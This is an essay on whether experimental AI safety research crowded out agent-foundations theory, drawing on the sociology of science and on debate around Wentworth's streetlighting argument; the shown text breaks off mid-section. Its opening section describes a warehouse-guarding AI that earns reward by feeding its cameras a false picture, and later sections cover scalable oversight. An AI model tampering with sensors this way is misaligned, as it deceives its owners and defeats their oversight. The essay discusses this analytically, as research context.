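# When applied work displaces core theory: unsettled fields, AI safety and disciplinary boundaries

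## The claim and how it could be tested

In some research fields, practical work takes over before researchers have settled the basic theory. Several people in AI safety, which tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, believe this has happened in their field. They say the mathematics and philosophy of intelligent agents once had a leading place, but the field turned to experiments on existing AI models because experiments are easier. Their opponents agree that the field turned to experiments, but think it was sensible to move to problems that somebody can solve.

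Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend. Theorists worry most about superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Agent foundations research uses mathematics and philosophy to study what goals, beliefs and decisions are for any intelligent agent, in order to understand alignment. Empirical alignment research uses experiments on existing AI models to try to make those models or their successors act as intended.

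Sensor tampering is an example of a theoretical problem. Suppose an AI system guards a warehouse, and its owners train it by watching camera footage and rewarding it when nothing seems to be missing. A capable enough system can earn the reward either by guarding the goods or by feeding the cameras a false picture. The footage looks the same either way, so the owners cannot detect the failure, learn from it or train it away. The problem is how to get the system to report what it knows without relying on accurate sensors. Alignment researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge, and the theorist John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), treats it as one of the hard problems at the core of the subject. Agent foundations in the narrow sense is even more abstract and includes questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal.

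Experimenters take a different approach to the related problem of scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI models that know more than their supervisors. Progress is hard to measure, because a supervisor who knows less than the model cannot easily tell whether the supervision worked. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a way round this called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a subject, such as medicine, in which the model's ability lies between a layperson's and an expert's. The layperson uses the technique being tested to try to get correct behaviour out of the model, and the expert grades the result. Researchers hope that a technique that does well will also work in subjects where no expert exists. Sandwiching cannot test whether it will, but it does let a researcher finish a study and report a score, whereas someone who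 spends a year on sensor tampering may have no result to report.

Wentworth argues that most of the field has chosen problems because they are easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on them. A commenter on his post replied that much of this is correct prioritisation by tractability, and that the field, including agent foundations, grows every year. The dispute resumed in June 2026, when Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, without taking a side on whether that was a mistake. They counted only the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a theoretical research bet of Paul Christiano's; probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered individuals. A commenter on their post put the number at a few hundred people by also counting those doing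 research on current models whose lessons seemed likely to carry over.

Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will hold for much stronger ones. If they do, the experimenters are already working on parts of the final problem. Another commenter argued that what works on current systems may tell researchers little about superintelligent ones, and that anyone whose aim is to align current systems will drift towards methods that succeed only because the models are weak. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), reports that more capable models have so far also been better aligned on several measures, though the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. His trend covers only existing models, so people can accept it and still doubt that the lessons will hold for much stronger ones. Historians of the field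 can study whether applied work displaced theory without first settling whether the change was wise.

### Theory, experiment and use

Both camps tend to confuse the distinction between theory and experiment, which is about method, with the distinction between basic and applied research, which is about purpose. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, whose definitions statisticians use to count research spending, keeps the two separate. It defines basic research as "experimental or theoretical work" that seeks the foundations of phenomena with no particular application in view, and applied research as work aimed primarily at a specific practical objective. A mathematician who proves a bound on the strength of a particular cipher is therefore doing applied theory, and an experimenter who studies how neural networks generalise may be doing basic research.

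The fear that applied research crowds out pure research is much older than AI safety. Vannevar Bush, who led American research in the Second World War, gave a classic statement of it in his 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*. In the lecture *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes recounts that Bush endorsed a kind of Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. Bush expected applied research to drive out pure research wherever the two were mixed.

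In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes argued that the opposition between basic and applied research is false. His model case was Louis Pasteur, who sought a fundamental understanding of microbes in order to solve practical problems such as disease in silkworms and sheep and the spoiling of wine. Pasteur would belong at both ends of a single line from basic to applied research, so Stokes replaced the line with two independent questions, whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind.

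| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | Not empty, but Stokes gave it no name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr wanted a model of the atom and had no immediate application in mind. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an electrical effect, wrote it in his notebook and went back to making lamps. Stokes repeats Nathan Rosenberg's remark that a more curious Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron. In *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, the psychologist David Klahr points out that Stokes ranked no quadrant, including Pasteur's, above the others and did not ask governments to favour one.

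*RIP*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that the scheme sorts research by what the researcher wanted at the time, which is a poor guide to what the work turns out to be. This matters for any count of researchers. For example, the Bell Labs physicists who discovered the transistor effect had to invent a transistor to demonstrate it. Asking scientists which sort of work they do is also unreliable, because the terms are not purely descriptive. Kaldewey and Schauz (2018), in *Basic and Applied Research*, trace how the two terms became a way of managing conflicting demands on science, and how calling work "basic research" also claimed autonomy for it. Evidence about which problems people choose and what they accept as success is safer than evidence about motives or labels.

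Applied work is research whose problems and standards of success come from a practical task, whether its methods are experimental or mathematical. Core theory means the general concepts and results that researchers in a field treat as explaining their subject, and from which the field's other work is meant to follow.

Almost all AI safety research has a practical aim, which places it in either Pasteur's or Edison's quadrant on Stokes's grid. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose to define the field as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Agent foundations, which people pursue for the sake of alignment, then belongs in Pasteur's quadrant rather than Bohr's. So does much experimental work, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to give a causal account of what happens inside a model. A fall in the ratio of theorists to experimenters would therefore not by itself show that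 the field had given up on understanding. Showing that would require evidence of a shift towards Edison's quadrant, where work improves a model's behaviour without investigating why the improvement occurs.

### Four tests

Displacement means that applied work takes over the people, money, prestige or standards of judgement that core theory had. Growth alongside theory is something else. A field has unsettled foundations when its researchers disagree on its basic concepts, methods and standards of success. The claim that applied work displaced theory in an unsettled field therefore has four parts, and each can fail separately:

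1. Core theory once held the centre of the field.
2. It lost people, money or prestige, in share or in absolute numbers.
3. Applied standards came to judge theoretical work.
4. The unsettled state of the foundations was among the causes.

A commenter on Wentworth's post credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, with pioneering the field and with articulating and promoting agent foundations. That shows early influence, but theory was central only if other researchers treated its results as the ones their own work depended on.

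Theorists can become a smaller share of a field even as their number grows. For example, a hypothetical field might have 20 theorists among 40 researchers and, ten years later, 40 among 800. The theorists' share has dropped from 50 per cent to 5 per cent while their number has doubled. A theorist in that field may well feel displaced, and may find it harder to get a hearing at conferences, but the theoretical programme has lost only its prominence. A fall in the number of theorists would be stronger evidence of displacement. A fall in share alone supports the claim only if prestige or standards of judgement also changed.

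The AI safety dispute offers some evidence about standards. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and now favours agent foundations, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that in 2015 MIRI's Nate Soares described its research as guided by the question, what "would we still be unable to solve, even if the ..." That standard makes no reference to any existing system. In the 2026 exchange, by contrast, a commenter held that theoretical alignment is in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits in with large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. An ARC researcher replied that ARC's methods do fit, since one could apply them to LLMs. Both treated usefulness for current systems as a fair demand on theory. Two remarks in a comment thread are thin evidence of what a whole field expects, and records of hiring, funding and peer review would be stronger evidence.

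Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. The sociological thesis of finalization holds that a science's stage of theoretical development determines how far outside goals can steer it. This gives one reason to expect that unsettled theory contributes to a shift toward applied work, but an unsettled field may make that shift for other reasons. Isolating the effect of unsettled theory would require a comparison with a field that had settled theory and faced the same pressures. Weaker evidence would come from finding researchers who moved to applied work because they could not agree on what counted as theoretical progress.

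### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the field grew. Newcomers may have gone straight into experiments while the theorists carried on as before, which would make theory a smaller share of a larger field. If so, the number of theorists should hold steady or rise, and few applied researchers should be former theorists.

Another explanation is that the object of study changed. According to a commenter under *PSA*, people assumed five years earlier that human-level AI would require deep insight into intelligence, and hoped that the same insight would show how to steer it. Developers then got most of the way there with data, computing power and trial and error. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) likewise lists earlier worries that do not apply to LLMs. Science has followed technology in this way before: Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for the physics of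 surfaces that, as Stokes notes, no scientist had seen until manufacturers of electronic components made them. The dates fit this explanation less well, because Ngo places the start of a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic, empirical work around the founding of OpenAI in 2015, some seven years before ChatGPT. LLMs could have sped up the change without starting it. Ngo also disagrees that the new object makes the old theory useless, since he thinks an understanding of agents could help align neural networks that engineers built without that understanding.

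Short deadlines would push in the same direction, because researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years have reason to prefer work that will produce results by then. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work on alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done and not on track to finish in time. A commenter in the *PSA* thread who admires ARC's work set Christiano's school of thought aside and linked the heavy investment in incremental methods to a growing interest in aligning slightly superhuman systems first and "building the plane as we fly it". If deadlines are the cause, moves into applied work should cluster after forecasts shorten.

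Outside money may also have contributed to the shift away from theory. An essay in Reboot describes the commercial business of AI companies as a "financial sidequest" that complicates their work on alignment. Ngo goes further, arguing that incentives inside the companies led researchers to find safety reasons for work that made AI more powerful, though he is a party to the dispute and relies partly on recollection. The records ought to distinguish between money used to hire theorists away, which is displacement, and money used to pay for experimenters who would never have done theory, which is growth.

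Last, theory may have failed on its merits. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has been empirical rather than proof-based, so progress in aligning such networks probably will be too. The commenter on Wentworth's post who praised MIRI's early role explains theory's reputation differently, saying that MIRI in effect declared defeat and many people concluded that every approach of that type was doomed. One organisation's defeat is weak evidence against a whole line of research, and a programme that loses support for that reason has not failed on its merits.

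Participants also appeal to the history of science, without much success. One commenter under *PSA* claimed that since the eighteenth century every major science had grown by trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, with theory usually coming later. Another cited general relativity, which Einstein developed from a principle of 1907 into the field equations of 1915 largely by abstract reasoning. Commenters then discussed the builders of the first nuclear piles, who understood what a chain reaction was but had to measure quantities they could not calculate. They could not agree on whether the builders had a theory, and they had no shared definition of theory that might have settled the question.

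Several of these explanations can be true together, and some can be true alongside displacement. But the claim assumes that AI safety had a core theory to displace, and the field may never have had an agreed one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus even on which topics belong to the field. Wentworth writes that he had hoped alignment would leave its pre-paradigmatic stage, Thomas Kuhn's idea of a field that has no shared model of good work yet. This implies that he thinks alignment was still at that stage when theorists were most prominent. If that is right, agent foundations was an early and influential candidate for the core of the field, and applied work took away its chance to become the core.

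## Sociological theories of fields with unsettled theory

Wentworth calls alignment pre-paradigmatic, an idea from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn wanted to know how scientists work before they share a model of good research. One of his examples was the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many views of what electricity was as there were experimenters. Nobody could take the foundations for granted, so anyone writing a major book had to rebuild the subject from the beginning. Without a theory to identify the facts that mattered, researchers collected the ones that were easy to find. Many of these came from crafts such as medicine, calendar-making and metalworking, and Kuhn thought this was why technology had so often helped new sciences get started.

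Kuhn says this stage ends when one group achieves something that others want to copy. Benjamin Franklin's work did this for electricity, partly because he could explain the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Researchers then stop arguing over first principles and work on the puzzles the achievement left open, and they gradually ignore anyone who clings to an older school. In *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, Pfeffer (1993) quotes the sociologist Stephen Cole on sciences that never get this far. Without agreement on fundamentals, Cole wrote, scientists "will spend all their time debating assumptions and first principles".

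Kuhn also noticed that a mature group of scientists is unusually well insulated from public demands. Its members can choose problems that they have the tools to solve, whereas engineers and doctors often have to take on whatever is urgent. Researchers without a paradigm lack this protection. Applied work will not necessarily dominate their field as a result, but Kuhn's account does not require the first widely copied achievement to come from theorists. If alignment researchers came to treat a successful sandwiching experiment as their model of good work, Kuhn would probably have said that the field was acquiring its first paradigm, while a supporter of agent foundations might say that applied work had displaced core theory. They could agree about every event and still disagree about whether theory had been central to the field beforehand.

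### Finalization

Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, who worked in Starnberg in Bavaria, built on Kuhn to ask when people outside a science can influence the direction of its theory. They called the process finalization, from the Latin *finis*, an end or goal, and set out the thesis in a German paper of 1973 that appeared in English in 1976. They divided the development of a science into three stages:

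1. In the exploratory stage, no theory is strong enough to organise the field. Researchers experiment on all kinds of problems, classify what they find and propose competing theories. Chemistry was at this stage before Lavoisier and Dalton, and so was the study of electricity and magnetism before Maxwell.
2. In the paradigmatic stage, a theory determines which problems matter and in what order researchers should take them up. Outsiders who want something else have to wait or pay for work that the best people in the field regard as a distraction.
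3. In the final stage, a general theory has resolved the fundamental problems. Researchers can use it to tackle a great many new problems, but the theory gives them no reason to prefer one of these to another. Outside goals can then settle the choice.

Outside goals can therefore steer a science early and late, though in different ways, and have much less influence in between. In an exploratory field, outsiders can choose the problems because researchers have no strong scientific grounds for choosing others. Researchers often welcome this because practical problems bring money and institutions. In one example used in the 1970s, a government could direct scientists to work on cancer but could not give them a theory that made success likely.

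Fluid mechanics illustrates the late stage. Physicists have had the basic equations of fluid flow since the first half of the nineteenth century, but nobody can solve them exactly for most real flows. Researchers therefore develop special theories for particular situations, and whether those involve wings, pipelines or weather depends largely on what people want to build or predict. Finalization in this sense is more than applying finished knowledge, because it produces new scientific theories and outside goals influence what they are about.

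*Finalization in science* (Krohn, Schäfer and colleagues, 1983) uses agricultural chemistry as a historical case. The field's best-known founder, Justus von Liebig, spent the first part of his career as an organic chemist. According to *Agricultural Chemistry*, he became famous for a method he developed in 1831 to measure the elements in organic substances. In 1840 he published a book on the chemistry of farming. He argued that plants fed only on inorganic compounds such as water, carbon dioxide and ammonia, whereas many people then believed that they fed on humus, the decayed plant and animal matter in soil. If he was right, a chemist could work out what a crop removed from a field and how the farmer might replace it.

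The case fits the thesis well in that Liebig took his concepts and methods of measurement from general chemistry and his question from farming, and arrived at a new theory of plant nutrition that nobody could have deduced from general chemistry alone. It fits less well in two other respects. Liebig may at first have meant only to widen the domain of organic chemistry, and been drawn towards agricultural reform later by the success of his book and the quarrels over it. The chemistry of 1840 is also hard to call finished, because chemists did not yet agree on atomic weights and had no accepted theory of how atoms join together in organic molecules.

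A philosophical critic of the Starnberg group argued in 1982 that its members had never shown any theory to be "completed" in a sense that would support their thesis. If a theory is complete whenever its users have no plans to revise it, many theories qualify, including some that later turned out to be wrong. Nobody can tell which theories qualify if completeness means that no future discovery could force a revision. Without some independent sign of completeness, a historian will be tempted to call a theory mature because outsiders have begun to steer the work built on it, and using the theory's maturity to explain that steering would then be circular.

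Other critics, mostly in West Germany from 1976 onwards, read the thesis as an argument for political control of research. *Finalization, applied science, and science policy* (Niiniluoto, 1984) discusses it as part of a wider inquiry into whether anyone can plan science at all, and whether trying to damages its autonomy. These are reasonable worries about policy, but they don't show that the thesis is false, because a government could misuse a correct description of how sciences develop as easily as an incorrect one.

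The thesis implies that outside steering is normal in an unsettled field and should weaken as theory improves. The practical goals of much AI safety work therefore don't show that the field is "finalized", since a field can be open to outside goals either because its theory is finished or because it barely has one. In their 1973 paper, Böhme and his colleagues also suggested that internal control declines, whether or not theory is mature, when researchers partly give up the demand for causal explanation and study how things function, as they thought had happened in psychology. This resembles a move towards Edison's quadrant on Stokes's grid. Of the causes in the paper, it best matches the complaint about AI safety.

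### Whitley on uncertainty and dependence

Finalization theory concerns the content of a science, whereas the sociologist Richard Whitley was more interested in how far researchers control one another. He treated a science as an organisation in which people work for reputation, which they earn by persuading colleagues that their results matter. How much those colleagues can influence a researcher's choices depends on two properties of the field. Task uncertainty is how hard it is to predict the results of research and to know what they mean. Mutual dependence is how much researchers need one another's results, techniques and approval to make a contribution that counts.

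Physics since the Second World War and management studies are near opposite ends of both scales. A particle physicist needs accelerator time, detectors built by other people and a theory shared with colleagues, and can expect little credit for a measurement that has no bearing on anyone else's work. A management researcher can write a new definition of leadership, design a questionnaire around it and publish the results without relying on what others have meant by the word. Because colleagues have less power over the management researcher, a business school, a client or a local group of readers can have more influence on the work.

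In a passage that Pfeffer quotes, Whitley also observed that researchers may have standard techniques and still dispute what their results are worth. This can happen with a benchmark, which is a fixed task, dataset and score for comparing systems. Two laboratories that use the same safety benchmark can compare their scores exactly, but they may still disagree about whether a high score is evidence of anything about superintelligence.

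Whitley expected fields with high task uncertainty to be more influenced by local circumstances in what people study and how, and less likely to run systematic programmes across several employers. This suggests that applied work would take over in a scattered way, as different funders and employers pull different groups of researchers towards their own problems. A single applied programme could still come to dominate, but researchers would first have to depend on each other more, for example because they all needed the same models, computing power or benchmarks. So it matters whether empirical alignment research is one programme or a collection of company projects under a common name.

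### Pfeffer and the takeover of divided fields

In 1992 Jeffrey Pfeffer, who studies organisations at Stanford's business school, told an audience of organisation theorists that another discipline might take over their field. His 1993 article based on the talk rests on a measure he calls paradigm development. A field has a highly developed paradigm when its members agree on which methods, training and questions will advance knowledge. Lodahl and Gordon had asked academics in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science to rank seven disciplines by this kind of consensus, and the respondents largely agreed on the order.

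Consensus brings advantages that build on each other. Lodahl and Gordon found that physical science departments received more money than social science departments, even after adjusting for size and quality. Journals in the physical and biological sciences typically accepted 60 per cent or more of submissions, compared with 20 per cent or less in anthropology, sociology, psychology and political science. At major social science journals, two referees' recommendations on the same paper correlated at only about 0.25. A researcher in a divided field therefore spends more time rewriting rejected papers and has more reason to cultivate the people who make the decisions. Pfeffer inferred that divided fields tend to stay divided and fall further behind.

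They also import ideas. In 1992 Pfeffer searched the bibliographic databases of three disciplines and found 580 articles on sociology and 315 on psychology in the economics database. The sociology and psychology databases each held more than 1,000 articles that referred to economics. He gave no totals for the databases, so the imbalance may partly reflect their size. Another study he cites found that references to economists in two leading sociology journals had multiplied between 1970 and 1980 but had not increased since, which suggests a period of borrowing rather than a continuing takeover by economics.

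A field that imports its ideas has to keep negotiating its boundaries, and Pfeffer thought that in the extreme case a stronger neighbour would absorb it. Researchers in the neighbouring field might then answer its questions differently from how its own researchers would have. His example of change was political science, which came last in the consensus rankings. From the 1960s its researchers adopted many of the methods and assumptions of economics, including the idea that people act politically by calculating their own interests. By 1993 he considered it one of the more developed social sciences. Political science kept its name and departments, but economics took over its standards of judgement.

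Pfeffer believed that consensus in a field depends on what people do, not only on the subject matter. Economists study human beings too, and he saw no evidence that economic behaviour was easier to understand than organisations. His "sense" was that a close network of like-minded people had taken over positions of power and imposed their views on the field. He called for historical research to test this, which suggests that this part of his argument rested largely on impression. He warned that organisation theory would remain "ripe for either a hostile takeover from within or from outside".

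In *Theory Building in Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, Webster and Starbuck (1988) had already urged psychologists to adopt a shared paradigm and enforce it. They blamed slow progress in the psychology of work on a lack of consensus, too little use of theory to explain observations and too much confidence in generalising from data. Industrial psychology is a practical field with plenty of experiments and surveys, but applied work had evidently not supplied the missing theory.

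Pfeffer's critics took him to be asking for something similar. Cannella and Paetzold (1994), in *Pfeffer's Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, understood him to want a small elite to control publication and force a consensus by keeping out other views. Pfeffer had written that he was describing a trade-off without saying how scholars should make it, but his comparison of an open field to a weed patch left little doubt that he favored consensus.

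John Van Maanen, an ethnographer of organisations, opposed Pfeffer's call to narrow the field in an address to the same group in 1993. The published version, *Style as theory* (Van Maanen, 1995), argues that organisation theory already imitated science too much. The organisation theorist Van Maanen most admired was Karl Weick, who wrote rambling, literary essays and often declined to define his terms. Van Maanen also argued that a small group of experts should not control theory, because people who run organisations pick up ideas from organisation theorists, so theorising helps to create the organisations that the theories describe.

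Van Maanen and Pfeffer agreed about more than their tone suggests. Pfeffer (1995) began his reply, *Mortality, Reproducibility, and the Persistence of Styles of Theory*, by comparing Van Maanen's article to that autumn's American election campaigns, which he thought vicious and more emotional than reasoned. But Van Maanen had conceded that powerful people probably still won arguments too often by controlling publications, positions and resources. He differed from Pfeffer mainly over the purpose of the field. A field that aims to accumulate results can hardly do without some agreement on questions and methods, but if the aim is to offer many ways of seeing organisations, enforcing agreement destroys the field's value.

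Organisation theory has survived as a field since Pfeffer warned that it was vulnerable to takeover. In 2020 it had a new journal of its own, and its members were still arguing about how much variety to allow. This is only weak evidence against Pfeffer's warning, since he set no date and a field can remain vulnerable indefinitely.

Pfeffer's argument can explain a turn towards applied work only if the applied field's members agree more than their rivals do. Economics gained ground in political science with general, mathematical theory, but Pfeffer attributes its advantage to economists' agreement with one another. Machine learning, the study of systems that improve through data, may have this kind of agreement, because its researchers can often agree on whether one model performs better than another without agreeing on why. If so, it would rank as more developed than agent foundations on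 Pfeffer's measure, although neither has a settled general theory.

### Abbott on professional purity

The American sociologist Andrew Abbott's account of professional status points in the opposite direction. In 1981 he asked why professionals often look down on colleagues whom the public admires. He argued that professionals respect purity, the ability to exclude from one's work everything that falls outside professional knowledge. A family doctor sees patients whose illness is mixed up with money troubles, loneliness and fear. A specialist sees only patients whom another doctor has already sorted, and a consultant to specialists sees a still narrower medical problem. Colleagues give more respect to doctors whose work excludes more of these other troubles, while outsiders tend to value the doctor who deals with them directly.

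Professionals who want the respect of their peers therefore have a reason to move away from clients. Over time the profession may shift towards problems that its own members pose. On this view, the danger to an applied field is that its best people leave practical work for theory.

*Work and honor in the law* tests Abbott's thesis that status depends on the purity of professional work against the rival view that lawyers honour those who serve socially powerful clients. The two views make different predictions about lawyers who do messy work for important clients. Applied to AI safety, Abbott's thesis predicts that researchers will admire abstract work on agency more than a safety team's work preparing a product for release, while the rival view predicts that the team will rank higher if it works at a leading AI company.

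The chapter *Professional Impurities* distinguishes impurity in expertise, jurisdictions, clients, organisations and politics, and argues that some of these may raise a professional's status while others endanger it. A tie to a large company could do either, depending on what colleagues think of the company.

Abbott's professions also had a body of abstract knowledge that members recognised as theirs, which an unsettled field may lack. Without one, researchers can disagree about which work is pure. Mathematicians of agency and experimenters who study how neural networks work internally might each believe that their own work is closest to the fundamentals. Even where Abbott is right, prestige is only part of displacement. Theorists could keep their colleagues' admiration for years after the money and most new recruits had gone to applied work.

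### Boundary work

Disputes over who does fundamental work are also disputes over what counts as part of the field. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, gave the study of such disputes its name. He looked at how scientists themselves draw the line in public and what they gain by it, whereas philosophers had long looked for a property that all science has and nothing else does. He defined boundary work as the effort to attribute selected characteristics to science that set it apart from a rival activity.

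The physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, competed with the Church, and also with engineers and craftsmen, for public respect and money. He described science as empirical and useful when he was distinguishing it from religion. Many Britons believed that practical men had produced steam engines and telegraphs without much help from science. When Tyndall was distinguishing science from the work of these men, he described it as theoretical, as the source of the knowledge that inventors relied on, and as worth pursuing for its own sake. He told a Glasgow audience in 1876 that brewers had learned from long experience the conditions of success but not the reasons for it. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was being dishonest, because science is both practical and theoretical, and a speaker can emphasize whichever side suits the occasion.

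In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and anatomists disputed who could call themselves scientists. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the shape of the skull, and their leading advocate, George Combe, invited the public to test this for themselves. Anatomists answered that only trained experts could judge, and that phrenologists escaped refutation by keeping their claims vague. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get a university chair or to form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Yet physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas. A discipline can absorb part of a rival's work and still exclude the people who did it, so historians need to follow both the ideas and the people.

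Officials in the Reagan administration feared that open publication was helping the Soviet military. A 1982 report by the American National Academy of Sciences tried to protect universities from controls by separating their basic research from the technology that others made with it. When the report's panel wanted to remind legislators why research deserved money, it emphasised research's contribution to technology and let the distinction blur. But by February 1983 the administration had begun a review that was more concerned with how to control sensitive papers than with whether to control them.

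From these cases, Gieryn concluded that people do boundary work when they want to expand into territory that others claim, keep authority and resources from rivals inside the field, or protect their independence. He expected the same style of argument between disciplines and specialties, so his account is relevant to current disputes over what AI safety includes. It gives a reason to be cautious about claims that theory is, or is no longer, real safety research, though it doesn't settle which side is right. People may redefine a field while it is actually losing theorists or money, or they may redefine it to try to cause that loss.

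### Predictions for an unsettled field

The theories differ over who gains, and they also differ over what there is to gain, from control of problems to prestige among colleagues.

| Theory | Who takes over | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic stage | Whichever group first produces work that the others copy, whether theoretical or applied | While rival schools still argue over first principles | Steady, cumulative progress among researchers who share no model of good work |
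| Finalization | Funders and others with outside goals, who influence the choice of problems | Before a paradigm forms and again after theory matures | An immature field that outside money cannot redirect, or a field in its middle stage that it redirects easily |
| Whitley's task uncertainty and mutual dependence | Several employers, funders and local audiences, each influencing part of the field | When results are hard to interpret and researchers can work without one another | One programme dominating while researchers still have little need of each other's results or methods |
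| Pfeffer's consensus | A neighbouring discipline or internal group whose members agree more on questions and methods | When members of the field are divided, especially if resources are scarce | A takeover by a group that is no more united than the field it takes over |
| Abbott's professional purity | Those who work furthest from clients, who gain prestige though not necessarily money | Once members recognise a common body of abstract knowledge | Colleagues giving the most respect to people who work closest to clients |
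| Gieryn's boundary work | No particular group; rivals redraw the boundary to suit their aims | When a group wants to expand, exclude rivals or protect its independence | Researchers describing their field in the same way whoever the rival is and whatever is at stake |

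## Models of how researchers are drawn to tractable problems

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) starts with individual researchers, whereas sociologists of science mostly explain what happens to whole fields. Wentworth calls the habit he objects to streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. He assumes that most alignment researchers are streetlighting rather than trying to prove it, refers doubters to other posts, and apologises for speculating about his colleagues' thinking. A reader can therefore accept that the mechanisms he describes exist without accepting that they have misdirected the field.

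### Wentworth's argument

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that sensor tampering illustrates. She learns why it is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI models argue against each other before a weaker judge. He gets some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and continues. Funders keep paying him because they can see his results, though nobody can easily measure whether he has made human survival more likely.

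If the same thing happens to hundreds of newcomers, most of those who stay will work on problems that yield results quickly, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could also be the right ones, since selection would favour them whether or not they were.

He treats AI companies as a special case. A chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and also needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul, whose names point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Paul Christiano. Eliezer thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Sam barely manages to read Paul's views as allowing a race in some circumstances, so he adopts them as company policy, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than Paul's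 own. In this story the company selects a theory of safety and then hires researchers to work under it, all of whom could be sincere.

Newcomers lean towards easy problems even before anyone has rewarded them for it, which selection does not explain. Wentworth explains it with a third character, Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She reaches the central difficulty, doing without accurate sensors, but sees nowhere to begin and reflexively turns to something easier. Wentworth calls this flinching away. Afterwards, she may justify the switch by adding a simplifying assumption and saying that the problem is impossible without it, or by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she does not consider how to justify it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

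Wentworth blames recruitment for the number of Carols. He says most newcomers in recent years came through student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that these clubs attract fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks people need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to see how to start on the hard problems, though he does not insist on the qualification and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He would recruit physicists and encourage them to form a community mostly separate from the present field. His model is ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory where he met people who did see how to start.

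These mechanisms would produce different patterns of behavior. If selection were the main cause, many people would have tried theory for a few months and left. If most newcomers flinched, few would have seriously tried it. If ability were the main constraint, people with long mathematical training would persist where others gave up. Wentworth does not count any of these groups and relies largely on his own conversations with researchers.

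### Replies to Wentworth

Wentworth's own story gives some support to the reply that much streetlighting is correct prioritisation. Alice is right that she is making no progress. If another year of her time would achieve nothing, she should leave, however important the problem is. Her departure is a loss only if she would eventually have made progress, or if it discourages someone else who would have.

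A later review of the post quotes another reply, a comment by Leo Gao that in most fields "most work will be crap (often predictably so ex ante)", partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. Weak papers and bad incentives therefore don't show that a field is making no progress. Wentworth answered in the comments that he was complaining about which work becomes popular, and that in alignment the most popular work is also poor. The reply was that popularity had been a bad guide in AI research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale. This weakens Wentworth's inference from what is popular, but it also means that theorists' unpopularity is no evidence against them.

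Commenters also disagreed about whether flinching happens. One doubted it because people in the field gain status by pointing out new difficulties. He judged that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem. Another recalled that five years earlier researchers had said openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat. The two may know different people. The flinching account is hard to test by argument, because Wentworth expects Carol to respond to each refutation with a new rationalisation. A researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier problem would also defend the choice, so a critic has to examine the reason itself.

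The reviewer who quoted Gao says that Wentworth is wrong about several checkable facts, including the technical background of scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, but gives no figures. The reviewer grants that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy, but treats most of the post as a complaint that other researchers do not share Wentworth's taste for methods like those of physics. A second reviewer finds the account of flinching and recruitment insightful but objects to the assumption that alignment is a field for solving one given problem. This reviewer thinks people with good research taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity. If so, a researcher who turns away from the hardest problem may still be contributing to core theory.

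### Selection for output

Bob's success resembles a process that Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated in *The natural selection of bad science*. They wanted to know whether research could get worse while every scientist remained honest. Their argument requires that research methods vary, that some methods help careers more than others, and that new researchers copy the methods of successful ones.

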